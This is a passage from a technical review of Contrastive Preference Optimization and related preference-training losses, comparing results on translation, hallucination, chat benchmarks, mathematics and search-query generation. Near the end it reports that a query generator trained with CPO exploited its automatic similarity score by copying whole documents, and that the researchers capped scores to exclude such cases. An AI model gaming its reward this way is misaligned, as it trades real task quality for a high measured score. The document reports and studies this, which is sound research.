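CPO made the model slightly worse. XCOMET-XL, a smaller model related to the scorer in the original experiment, fell by 0.4 points in both directions, and BLEU fell by about 4 points out of English and 6 into English. COMET-22 out of English rose from 90.1 to 90.2. Besides the loss, the first paper's gains evidently required pairs ranked by a scorer, a starting model with room to improve by that scorer's standard, or both.

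DPO with the likelihood term did about as well as CPO, or marginally better. This repeats the original finding that the reference model matters little once that term is present. Without the term, DPO produced almost unusable text when translating from English, even though it still had its reference model. Xu, Murray and colleagues set β to 0.1 in all their experiments, which is far too low for SimPO and may partly explain its score of zero.

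It is less clear why CPO collapsed in the other study but not here. One likely reason is that X-ALMA had just finished supervised training on the same reference translations, which would have made them more probable and the gaps less negative.

ARPO, short for adaptive-rejection preference optimisation, changes one thing in the CPO loss. It multiplies the dispreferred answer's log-probability by a factor τ between 0 and 1:

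L_ARPO = −log σ(β log π_θ(y_w|x) − τβ log π_θ(y_l|x)) − log π_θ(y_w|x)

τ = min(exp(1.5d) − 1, 1)

Here d is the absolute difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token. When the averages are equal, τ is 0 and the dispreferred answer has no effect. When d reaches 0.46, τ reaches 1 and the loss becomes ordinary CPO. Hejna and colleagues' main method uses a fixed factor in place of τ.

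Suppose a preferred and a rejected translation are each 40 tokens long, with log-probabilities of −40 and −41, and β = 0.1. CPO's preference term raises the first log-probability and lowers the second with equal gradient weights of 0.048. Under ARPO, τ is 0.04 for this pair. If the gradient treats τ as a constant, the upward weight is 0.098 and the downward weight is 0.004. On words that the two translations share at the start, these opposing gradients cancel under CPO but leave a clear upward gradient under ARPO. ARPO is therefore close to supervised fine-tuning on the preferred translation when the pair is very similar.

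The distance d measures similarity only roughly, because two translations with no words in common can have the same average log-probability. ARPO would then hardly reject the worse one. Even so, it raised COMET-22 in all 98 translation directions that Xu, Murray and colleagues tested, and XCOMET-XL in 95 of them. The gains were modest. On the 2023 WMT sets, COMET-22 rose from 85.7 to 86.1 out of English and from 83.4 to 84.1 into English.

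### Training against hallucinated translations

CPO has been more impressive on the narrower problem of hallucinated translations. Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, started from ALMA-7B-R, the smaller model that Xu and colleagues had already trained with CPO. It still occasionally produced translations with little relation to the source, often repeating the same phrase. These failures barely affect average quality scores because they occurred in only 0.127% of sentences.

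To build preference pairs, Tang and colleagues had the model translate 2 to 10 million English news sentences into each of five languages. An automatic detector flagged hallucinations, which became the dispreferred answers. For the preferred answers, they sampled 40 new translations of each flagged sentence and took the one closest in meaning to the source. This gave about 16,600 pairs. Native speakers confirmed severe errors in 97% of the flagged Chinese translations and 87% of the German ones.

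They also shifted the margin according to how bad the hallucination was:

z = β[Δ + log(h_w/h_l)]

The detector's scores h_w and h_l are higher for worse translations, so the logarithm is negative and a pair with a large difference keeps its weight for longer. But the shift is small. Scores of 0.25 and 0.75 move the gap by only 1.1, while gaps between whole sentences are often in the tens. This may be why Tang and colleagues found this version only slightly better than standard CPO.

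After training, the hallucination rate on 500,000 unseen sentences fell from 0.127% to 0.005%. The average COMET score also fell, from 81.8 to 80.8, but mixing in the original ALMA-R pairs brought it back to 81.6 at the same hallucination rate. For French, Italian and Spanish, which were not in the preference data, the hallucination rate fell from 0.273% to 0.030%.

Their test of the two loss terms is especially informative. The table counts hallucinations in a separate set of about half a million sentences.

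| English into | Starting model | Preference term alone | Likelihood term alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 202 | 10 | 216 | 7 |
| German | 47 | 5 | 124 | 1 |
| Icelandic | 384 | 72 | 441 | 37 |
| Russian | 186 | 83,836 | 127 | 2 |
| Chinese | 2,178 | 174 | 931 | 73 |

Tang and colleagues report that the preference term alone performed poorly, with an average hallucination rate of 3.556%, nearly all of it from Russian. In the other four languages, the preference term removed 91% of the hallucinations, while the likelihood term alone increased them in three. Here the preference term accounts for most of the improvement, and the likelihood term seems mainly to prevent a collapse like the one in Russian. The two terms had different roles in the original experiment, and the difference makes sense when the dispreferred answer is badly wrong instead of nearly right.

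Tang and colleagues used the same detector to find the hallucinations and to evaluate the result, but a second detector, which looks for repeated phrases, also showed an improvement. They did not test DPO, so their results support the two-term loss but do not show that dropping the reference model is necessary.

### Since 2024

The claim that ALMA-13B-R matched GPT-4 and the competition winners applies only to a 2023 version of GPT-4 and to systems from 2021 to 2023. On the 2023 WMT test sets, X-ALMA's COMET-22 scores equal or beat ALMA-13B-R's in all six directions that both models cover, with the largest lead, 86.7 to 85.0, from English into Chinese. X-ALMA's supervised version was already ahead in the three directions out of English, so preference training explains only part of the difference. A search found no ranking from 2025 or 2026 that includes either model, so it is unknown how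 they compare with current systems.

*Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) credits CPO, along with reinforcement learning from human feedback and DPO, with reviving interest in preference training for translation. It extends preference learning to the relation between translations made with and without surrounding context. *CRPO* (2025) argues that CPO and similar methods are sensitive to data quality because they train offline, on a fixed set of answers. Its own method selects pairs using both the policy's confidence and a quality score. The collapse that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues produced by changing only the source of the preferred answers supports CRPO's criticism.

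*Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces fixed pairs with GRPO, an algorithm in which the policy writes a group of translations for each sentence during training. Each translation's credit is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The policy therefore learns from its current mistakes, but it has to generate new text throughout training. GRPO's objective also includes a KL penalty towards a reference model, which CPO was designed to remove.

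## Other preference losses and the results on chat and instruction tasks

Researchers who train chat models usually treat CPO as one of several alternatives to DPO. These losses differ mainly in whether they use a reference model, whether they sum or average log-probabilities over tokens, how they limit the margin, and whether they include a likelihood term. The last column of the table gives the setting that selects each loss in TRL's CPO trainer.

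| Loss | Reference model | Log-probabilities | Target for the margin | Likelihood term | CPO trainer setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | Summed | None | No | None (separate trainer) |
| CPO | No | Summed | None | Yes | sigmoid (default) |
| SLiC-HF | No | Summed | Flat beyond δ | Yes | hinge |
| IPO | Yes | Summed or averaged | Minimum at 1/(2τ) | No | ipo, without the reference model |
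| ORPO | No | Averaged | None | Yes | None (separate trainer) |
| SimPO | No | Averaged | Threshold γ, no minimum | No | simpo, with cpo_alpha at 0 |
| CPO-SimPO | No | Averaged | Threshold γ, no minimum | Yes | simpo, with cpo_alpha above 0 |
| AlphaPO | No | Averaged | Threshold γ, no minimum | No | alphapo |

### How each loss compares two answers

SLiC-HF, which Zhao and co-authors published in 2023, is CPO's closest relative. As Meng and colleagues write it, the loss for one pair is

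max(0, δ − Δ) − λ log π_θ(y_w|x).

The first part is a hinge that falls linearly as the gap widens and stays at zero once the gap reaches δ. All pairs with a gap below δ therefore have the same weight, and pairs above it have none. As β grows, CPO's preference term approaches this shape with δ = 0.

IPO, by Azar and co-authors, uses a squared loss:

(Δ − Δ_ref − 1/(2τ))²

The IPO loss is lowest when training has widened the gap by exactly 1/(2τ), which is 5 for τ = 0.1. If a share η of judges prefers y_w, the average loss is lowest when the gap has changed by (2η − 1)/(2τ). For the same τ, the best change is 4 when nine in ten judges agree and 5 when all do. IPO therefore avoids the infinite target that DPO has for unanimous preferences.

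ORPO compares odds instead of probabilities. Let p be the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, which is the exponential of its average log-probability. The loss is

−log p_w − λ log σ(log[p_w/(1 − p_w)] − log[p_l/(1 − p_l)]).

If p_w is 0.5 and p_l is 0.4, the log-probabilities differ by 0.22 and the log-odds by 0.41. Using odds magnifies the gap between answers whose tokens are already likely, but has little effect when both probabilities are small. ORPO has the same two-part structure as CPO but averages both parts over tokens, so the balance between them depends less on answer length.

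SimPO's loss contains only a preference term, with averaged log-probabilities and a target margin γ. Meng and colleagues chose β = 2.0 and γ = 1.6 for the Mistral model that they fine-tuned themselves. With these values, a pair's weight falls to one half when the average gap is 0.8 per token, meaning that a typical token of the preferred answer is 2.2 times as probable as one of the dispreferred answer. Meng and colleagues point out that βΔ_ref plays the same role in DPO as γ does in SimPO.

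CPO-SimPO adds CPO's likelihood term to this loss and keeps SimPO's averaging over tokens.

AlphaPO, by Gupta and co-authors, changes the reward in SimPO. According to Hugging Face, it replaces log p with

r = (1 − p^(−α))/α,

which approaches log p as α approaches zero. If p is the geometric mean used in SimPO, lowering both answers' log p by an amount c multiplies the difference between their rewards by exp(αc). SimPO and CPO's preference term don't change when both fall together. With a negative α, a shared fall narrows the margin of a correctly ranked pair and raises the loss, which counteracts likelihood displacement. A positive α does the opposite. The AlphaPO abstract claims relative improvements of about 7% to 10% over SimPO and 15% to 50% over DPO on the instruct versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

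### Finite targets compared with label smoothing

Label smoothing, the hinge, IPO's squared loss and SimPO's γ all refer to a particular margin, but they treat pairs beyond it differently. The table sets that margin to 2.2 for all four, the target for label smoothing with ε = 0.1, and shows how strongly each pushes a pair's actual margin. Positive values widen the pair's margin and negative values narrow it.

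| Margin | Smoothed sigmoid | Hinge | Squared | Sigmoid with γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.882 | 1 | 12.4 | 0.998 |
| 0 | 0.400 | 1 | 4.4 | 0.900 |
| 2.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 4 | −0.082 | 0 | −3.6 | 0.142 |
| 8 | −0.100 | 0 | −11.6 | 0.003 |

The hinge loss stops widening the margin once it is large enough, but never narrows it. IPO's squared loss also narrows margins that exceed its target, and its pull grows without limit as the margin moves away from the target in either direction. This makes IPO sensitive to labels that the policy strongly contradicts, because a pair with a margin of −4 has almost three times the pull of a pair at 0. Label smoothing limits the forward pull to 0.9 and the backward pull to 0.1.

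SimPO's γ increases the pressure to widen margins, whereas label smoothing reduces it. Unlike label smoothing, γ doesn't give the loss a minimum. When Meng and colleagues raised γ, the policy ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its AlpacaEval 2 score rose and then fell. The average log-likelihood of preferred answers also dropped, so a larger γ may worsen the displacement that the likelihood term is meant to prevent.

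IPO measures the margin from the reference model's gap, so all pairs start below the target, unlike pair C under smoothed CPO. Combining smoothing with SimPO raises the smoothing target by γ if the code subtracts γ before smoothing. With γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the loss is lowest when β times the average gap per token is 2.7. At β = 2, that gap is 1.35.

### What TRL's CPO trainer offers

The trainer's hinge option is close to SLiC-HF. Hugging Face describes β as the reciprocal of the margin, which implies a preference term of max(0, 1 − βΔ). At β = 0.1, this is SLiC-HF's hinge with δ = 10, multiplied by 0.1. The option also includes a likelihood term by default.

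The ipo option differs more from the original method, because the trainer has no reference model. It also averages log-probabilities over tokens, which Hugging Face attributes to the IPO paper, although Meng and colleagues give a formula that sums them. If the code uses the published target of 1/(2τ), with β in place of τ, the default β of 0.1 sets a target gap of 5 per token. A typical preferred token would have to be about 150 times as probable as a dispreferred one. Training is unlikely to get near that, so the target is unlikely to limit the gap in practice. Raising β to 1 lowers the target to 0.5 per token.

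The CPO trainer was still experimental in August 2026, when Hugging Face's *Paper Index* gave 1.10.0 as the latest stable release. The list of trainers in Hugging Face's *TRL* marked CPO and ORPO as experimental, but not DPO and KTO. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* warns that the programming interface of another experimental trainer may change without notice, so anyone publishing a CPO result should state the exact library version.

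### CPO and DPO on chat benchmarks

In 2024, Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with eight baselines, including CPO. They used Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each in a Base and an Instruct version. For the Base version, they fine-tuned the pretrained model on UltraChat, a set of 200,000 conversations, and then trained it on UltraFeedback pairs. For the Instruct version, they started from the developer's released chat model, sampled five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and used PairRM, a small ranking model, to choose the best and worst.

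The evaluation used three benchmarks, with GPT-4 models as judges. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions. Arena-Hard has 500 technical questions and compares the model's answers with those of a version of GPT-4. MT-Bench has 80 questions, and the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10.

| Model | Loss | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
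| Mistral Base | CPO | 9.8 | 8.9 | 6.9 | 5.4 | 1,827 |
| | DPO | 15.1 | 12.5 | 10.4 | 5.9 | 1,477 |
| | SimPO | 21.5 | 20.8 | 16.6 | 6.0 | 1,868 |
| Mistral Instruct | CPO | 23.8 | 28.8 | 22.6 | 6.3 | 3,245 |
| | DPO | 26.8 | 24.9 | 16.3 | 6.3 | 1,808 |
| | SimPO | 32.1 | 34.8 | 21.0 | 6.6 | 2,193 |
| Llama 3 Base | CPO | 12.3 | 13.7 | 11.6 | 6.0 | 2,495 |
| | DPO | 18.2 | 15.5 | 15.9 | 6.5 | 1,585 |
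| | SimPO | 22.0 | 20.3 | 23.4 | 6.6 | 1,795 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | CPO | 28.9 | 32.2 | 28.8 | 7.0 | 2,166 |
| | DPO | 40.3 | 37.9 | 32.6 | 7.0 | 1,883 |
| | SimPO | 44.7 | 40.5 | 33.8 | 7.0 | 1,825 |

The MT-Bench column uses GPT-4 Turbo as judge, and the lengths are for AlpacaEval 2. In every setting, CPO improved on the starting model's length-controlled score by 1.4 to 6.7 points but scored 3.0 to 11.4 points below DPO. MT-Bench scores differ little between the methods, which Meng and colleagues attribute to the benchmark's small size and scoring procedure.

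The paper gives two sets of CPO scores for Llama 3 Base. The table uses the set from the detailed results, which also report answer lengths. The main results instead give CPO a length-controlled score of 10.8 and a raw score of 8.1 on AlpacaEval 2, and 5.8 on Arena-Hard. The detailed results list the same two AlpacaEval 2 scores for RRHF, another baseline, so the rows were probably mixed up. The detailed version is more plausible because its raw score for CPO is higher than the length-controlled one, which fits CPO's unusually long answers. DPO scores higher than CPO in both versions. The main and detailed results also have smaller differences in a few Arena-Hard scores for Mistral Base, including CPO's, which is 5.8 in the detailed results.

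CPO did about as well as SLiC-HF. Their length-controlled scores, with CPO first, were 9.8 and 10.9 on Mistral Base, 23.8 and 24.1 on Mistral Instruct, 12.3 and 12.1 on Llama 3 Base, and 28.9 and 26.9 on Llama 3 Instruct. The two losses differ only in the shape of the preference term, so the choice between a sigmoid and a hinge seems to have made little difference here.

Because it doesn't use a reference model, SimPO took about 20% less time and used about 10% less memory per GPU than an ordinary implementation of DPO. Both figures are close to the earlier estimates. CPO should save about the same, since it also runs only one model.

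### Averaging and the likelihood term

Several extra runs by Meng and colleagues help explain why CPO scored below DPO. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores. The last column shows results for Llama 3 Instruct with new preference labels from ArmoRM, a stronger reward model than PairRM.

| Loss | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct | Llama 3 Instruct, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 9.8 | 23.8 | 34.1 |
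| SimPO without length averaging | 11.9 | 19.1 | – |
| SimPO with a likelihood term | – | – | 41.4 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 53.7 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 48.2 |
| DPO with length averaging | 21.0 | 21.7 | – |

Length averaging accounts for much of SimPO's lead. Without it, SimPO becomes CPO's preference term with a margin γ and no likelihood term, and its score drops by 9.6 and 13.0 points on the two Mistral models. Meng and colleagues found that this version produced long, repetitive text. After training, it also gave preferred answers lower rewards than rejected ones on training pairs where the preferred answer was shorter. Both results fit the earlier analysis of answer length.

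Averaging helped DPO on Mistral Base but hurt it on Mistral Instruct. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to length bias, which is strong in UltraFeedback's original pairs, while the preferred and dispreferred answers in the Instruct pairs have similar lengths. With averaging, DPO came within half a point of SimPO on Mistral Base, so using a reference model did little harm there.

The effect of the likelihood term is less consistent. CPO scored 2.1 points below unaveraged SimPO on Mistral Base and 4.7 points above it on Mistral Instruct, though the comparison is rough because only SimPO has γ. Adding the likelihood term to full SimPO lowered the score by 12.3 points on Llama 3 Instruct. Hugging Face describes this combination, CPO-SimPO, as more stable and better performing, but the only figures available here contradict the claim of better performance, at least for AlpacaEval 2.

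On the new Llama 3 labels, switching CPO from sums to averages with a margin adds 7.3 points, and also removing the likelihood term adds another 12.3. In Xu and colleagues' translation experiments, however, the likelihood term was the main reason that CPO beat DPO. One possible explanation is that a good translation can be worded in only a few ways, so imitating it is useful, whereas a chat answer is only one of many good replies. The preferred chat answers may also have been little better than the starting model's usual output, since that model wrote them.

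### Mathematics and the cost of moving further

CPO looks much better on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that Meng and colleagues used to check whether preference training had damaged other abilities.

| Model | Before training | CPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base | 28.1 | 33.1 | 21.8 | 22.2 |
| Mistral Instruct | 40.5 | 38.7 | 40.3 | 35.3 |
| Llama 3 Base | 46.3 | 46.9 | 38.7 | 31.5 |
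| Llama 3 Instruct | 68.7 | 67.4 | 49.8 | 50.7 |

Llama 3 Instruct lost at most 4.1 points on GSM8K when trained with any of the four losses that include a likelihood term (CPO, SLiC-HF, ORPO and RRHF), and between 10 and 25 points with the other five. The same four losses gave the lowest length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2. Adding the likelihood term to SimPO on the new labels likewise raised its GSM8K score from 55.7 to 64.1 and lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score.

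Meng and colleagues suggest that preference losses may reduce mathematical ability because they fail to raise the preferred answer's probability, which matters when one changed token can make a solution wrong. However, the learning rate also had a large effect. At 1 × 10⁻⁶, SimPO lowered Llama 3 Instruct from 78.5 to 57.4 on a different version of the GSM8K test. At 4 × 10⁻⁷, the score fell only to 77.9, and the AlpacaEval 2 score was 38.8, still above CPO's 34.1 on the same training data. The smaller learning rate thus preserved mathematical ability about as well as the likelihood term did.

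Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, showed no such conflict. Its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 51.1 to 72.4 with SimPO and to 67.8 with DPO, while its GSM8K score changed by about a point in each case. Meng and colleagues did not train this model with CPO.

### The same settings for every method

Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, compared CPO, DPO, IPO and KTO without tuning any of them. They trained Mistral 7B models on about 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs for one epoch, with β = 0.1 and a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for all four methods.

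When training started from Mistral's released chat model, CPO scored lowest on MT-Bench, at 7.08. The supervised baseline scored 7.47, DPO and KTO both scored 7.51, and IPO scored 7.60. CPO also scored lowest on ARC, a test of school science questions, at 52.4, compared with 61.2 for the baseline and 63.5 for DPO. On the mathematics test GSM8K, CPO was slightly ahead of the others at 38.5, and DPO was last at 33.6. Meng and colleagues found the same pattern of weaker chat and better mathematics on three of their four models.

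Using the same settings for every loss does not make the test fair, because the losses need different settings. The earlier conversion by length suggests that β = 0.1 is too high for summed log-probabilities on long chat answers. Saeidi and colleagues also used batches of 8 pairs, so one pass through the data took nearly 7,900 updates, compared with about 490 at Meng and colleagues' batch size of 128. Saeidi and colleagues found that every method did best on MT-Bench with 1,000 to 10,000 pairs, so the full runs may have been too long. Meng and colleagues tuned CPO's settings and trained the same Mistral model on pairs built from its own answers. It then scored 7.5 on MT-Bench with GPT-4 as judge, the same as before this training.

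CPO did have an advantage when Saeidi and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning and trained the pretrained model directly on preference pairs. On MT-Bench, CPO and KTO then matched a supervised fine-tuned model, while DPO and IPO fell below it. CPO's likelihood term probably explains its result, since that term amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers. DPO has no such term, and its reference model here had not been fine-tuned for conversation.

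One of the paper's averages wrongly puts CPO ahead of DPO. For models that had supervised fine-tuning first, the paper reports an average over seven reasoning tests of 67.1 for CPO and 65.64 for DPO, but DPO's seven scores average 68.3. The 65.64 matches DPO's average for question answering, so it is probably a copying error.

### Search effort, length and judges

Meng and colleagues searched four learning rates for each loss. DPO and CPO also had three values of β each, which makes 12 combinations per loss if they ran them all, compared with 48 for SimPO. Given the reported standard deviations of at most 1.4, picking the best of 48 equally good runs instead of the best of 12 would add less than a point by luck. The larger search therefore explains little of SimPO's lead over DPO.

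The restriction on CPO's likelihood weight is more serious. Meng and colleagues fixed it at 1.0, but tried four values for the weight that balances the two terms in SLiC-HF, RRHF and ORPO. Since the likelihood term worsened SimPO's results so much, a lower weight might have helped CPO considerably. The smallest β in the search, 0.01, may also have been too large for CPO, as it was for DPO on two of the three chat models in Gorbatovski and colleagues' sweep. However, Haoran Xu, the first author of the CPO paper, helped check the CPO runs, so a basic implementation error is unlikely.

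Gorbatovski and colleagues' 2025 study is the best available test of whether the 2024 ranking holds when the losses are tuned more evenly. For Llama 3 Base, Meng and colleagues found that SimPO scored 3.8 points higher than DPO, and DPO scored 6.0 points higher than ORPO. On a Llama 3.1 model of the same size, the order is the same when each loss's three best runs are averaged, but the leads shrink to 0.8 and 0.5 points. Part of the change comes from tuning ORPO's β.

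That study left CPO out, and the CPO baseline in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* used an extreme γ, so the evidence for CPO's large deficit on chat comes from the 2024 experiments. The deficit might shrink with better tuning, as ORPO's did, though it was as large as 14.1 points on the new Llama 3 labels.

Correcting for answer length can reverse a ranking. On Mistral Instruct, CPO beat DPO by 3.9 points on raw AlpacaEval 2 scores and by 6.3 on Arena-Hard, but lost by 3.0 on AlpacaEval 2 scores corrected for length. Its answers were 79% longer than DPO's. Meng and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard favours long answers because it has no length penalty. They report that CPO's answers were on average 50% longer than SimPO's, but this holds only for Mistral Instruct. On AlpacaEval 2, CPO's answers were 39% and 19% longer than SimPO's on the Llama models, and slightly shorter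 on Mistral Base.

Using models to label the data and judge the results adds another difficulty. GPT-4 scored the original UltraFeedback pairs and a GPT-4 model judged the benchmarks, so a method that better matches GPT-4's scoring will score higher whether or not people prefer its outputs. Changing only the labelling model from PairRM to ArmoRM raised DPO's score on Llama 3 Instruct by 7.9 points. This put DPO with the new labels above SimPO with the old ones, which had led by 4.4 points. CPO gained 5.2 points from the same change. The choice of labeller can therefore matter as much as the choice between the stronger losses.

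Human votes provide one check on these automatic scores. Meng and colleagues submitted the SimPO version of Gemma 2 to Chatbot Arena, where users compare anonymous models. It ranked 25th in September 2024, compared with 36th for the original model. The votes confirm that SimPO improved the model, but they can't be used to rank SimPO against CPO or DPO because Meng and colleagues did not submit versions trained with those losses.

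### Generating search queries

Krastev and colleagues used CPO to train a model that writes search queries for documents. These queries are artificial training data for a reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. Earlier systems discarded 90% of the queries they generated, and the researchers hoped a better generator would mean discarding fewer.

One study trained Llama 3.1 8B on 100,000 examples from MS MARCO, a collection of search queries and passages. Each document had three candidate queries: one from the model, one from a 70-billion-parameter teacher and one from the dataset. The best and worst were picked using an automatic score based on similarity and shared words, much as in Xu and colleagues' translation data.

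The table shows the nDCG@10 scores of a reranker trained on the resulting queries. The score is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. The means are recalculated from the four scores in each row because the paper's printed average of 0.490 for CPO with the original prompt does not match the scores in that row.

| Query generator | TREC-COVID | NFCorpus | ArguAna | SciFact | Mean |
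|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, original prompt | 0.845 | 0.380 | 0.126 | 0.759 | 0.528 |
| CPO, original prompt | 0.778 | 0.372 | 0.253 | 0.746 | 0.537 |
| Untrained, reasoning prompt | 0.856 | 0.390 | 0.368 | 0.786 | 0.600 |
| CPO, reasoning prompt | 0.867 | 0.371 | 0.417 | 0.761 | 0.604 |
| CPO, prompt with matched examples | 0.769 | 0.368 | 0.609 | 0.749 | 0.624 |

With the original prompt, CPO lowered performance on three of the four datasets and raised the mean only because of ArguAna. When the model was prompted to reason first, CPO improved performance on two datasets and reduced it on the other two. The highest mean comes from a prompt with examples matched to the dataset, but Krastev and colleagues report no score for the untrained model with that prompt, so CPO may not be the cause. Switching from the original prompt to the reasoning prompt had a larger effect than CPO did.

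Training could also exploit the automatic score, because a query that copies the document is very similar to it. The trained model sometimes repeated the whole document. In one example, a CPO query that began with the document's words scored 99.6 out of 100, while the human-written query scored 36.1. Krastev and colleagues set an upper limit on scores in the training data to exclude such cases. When copied text is the preferred answer, both of CPO's terms reward copying, and DPO's loss would too. The experiment did not include DPO or supervised fine-tuning, so it cannot show whether another loss would have worked better with the same pairs.
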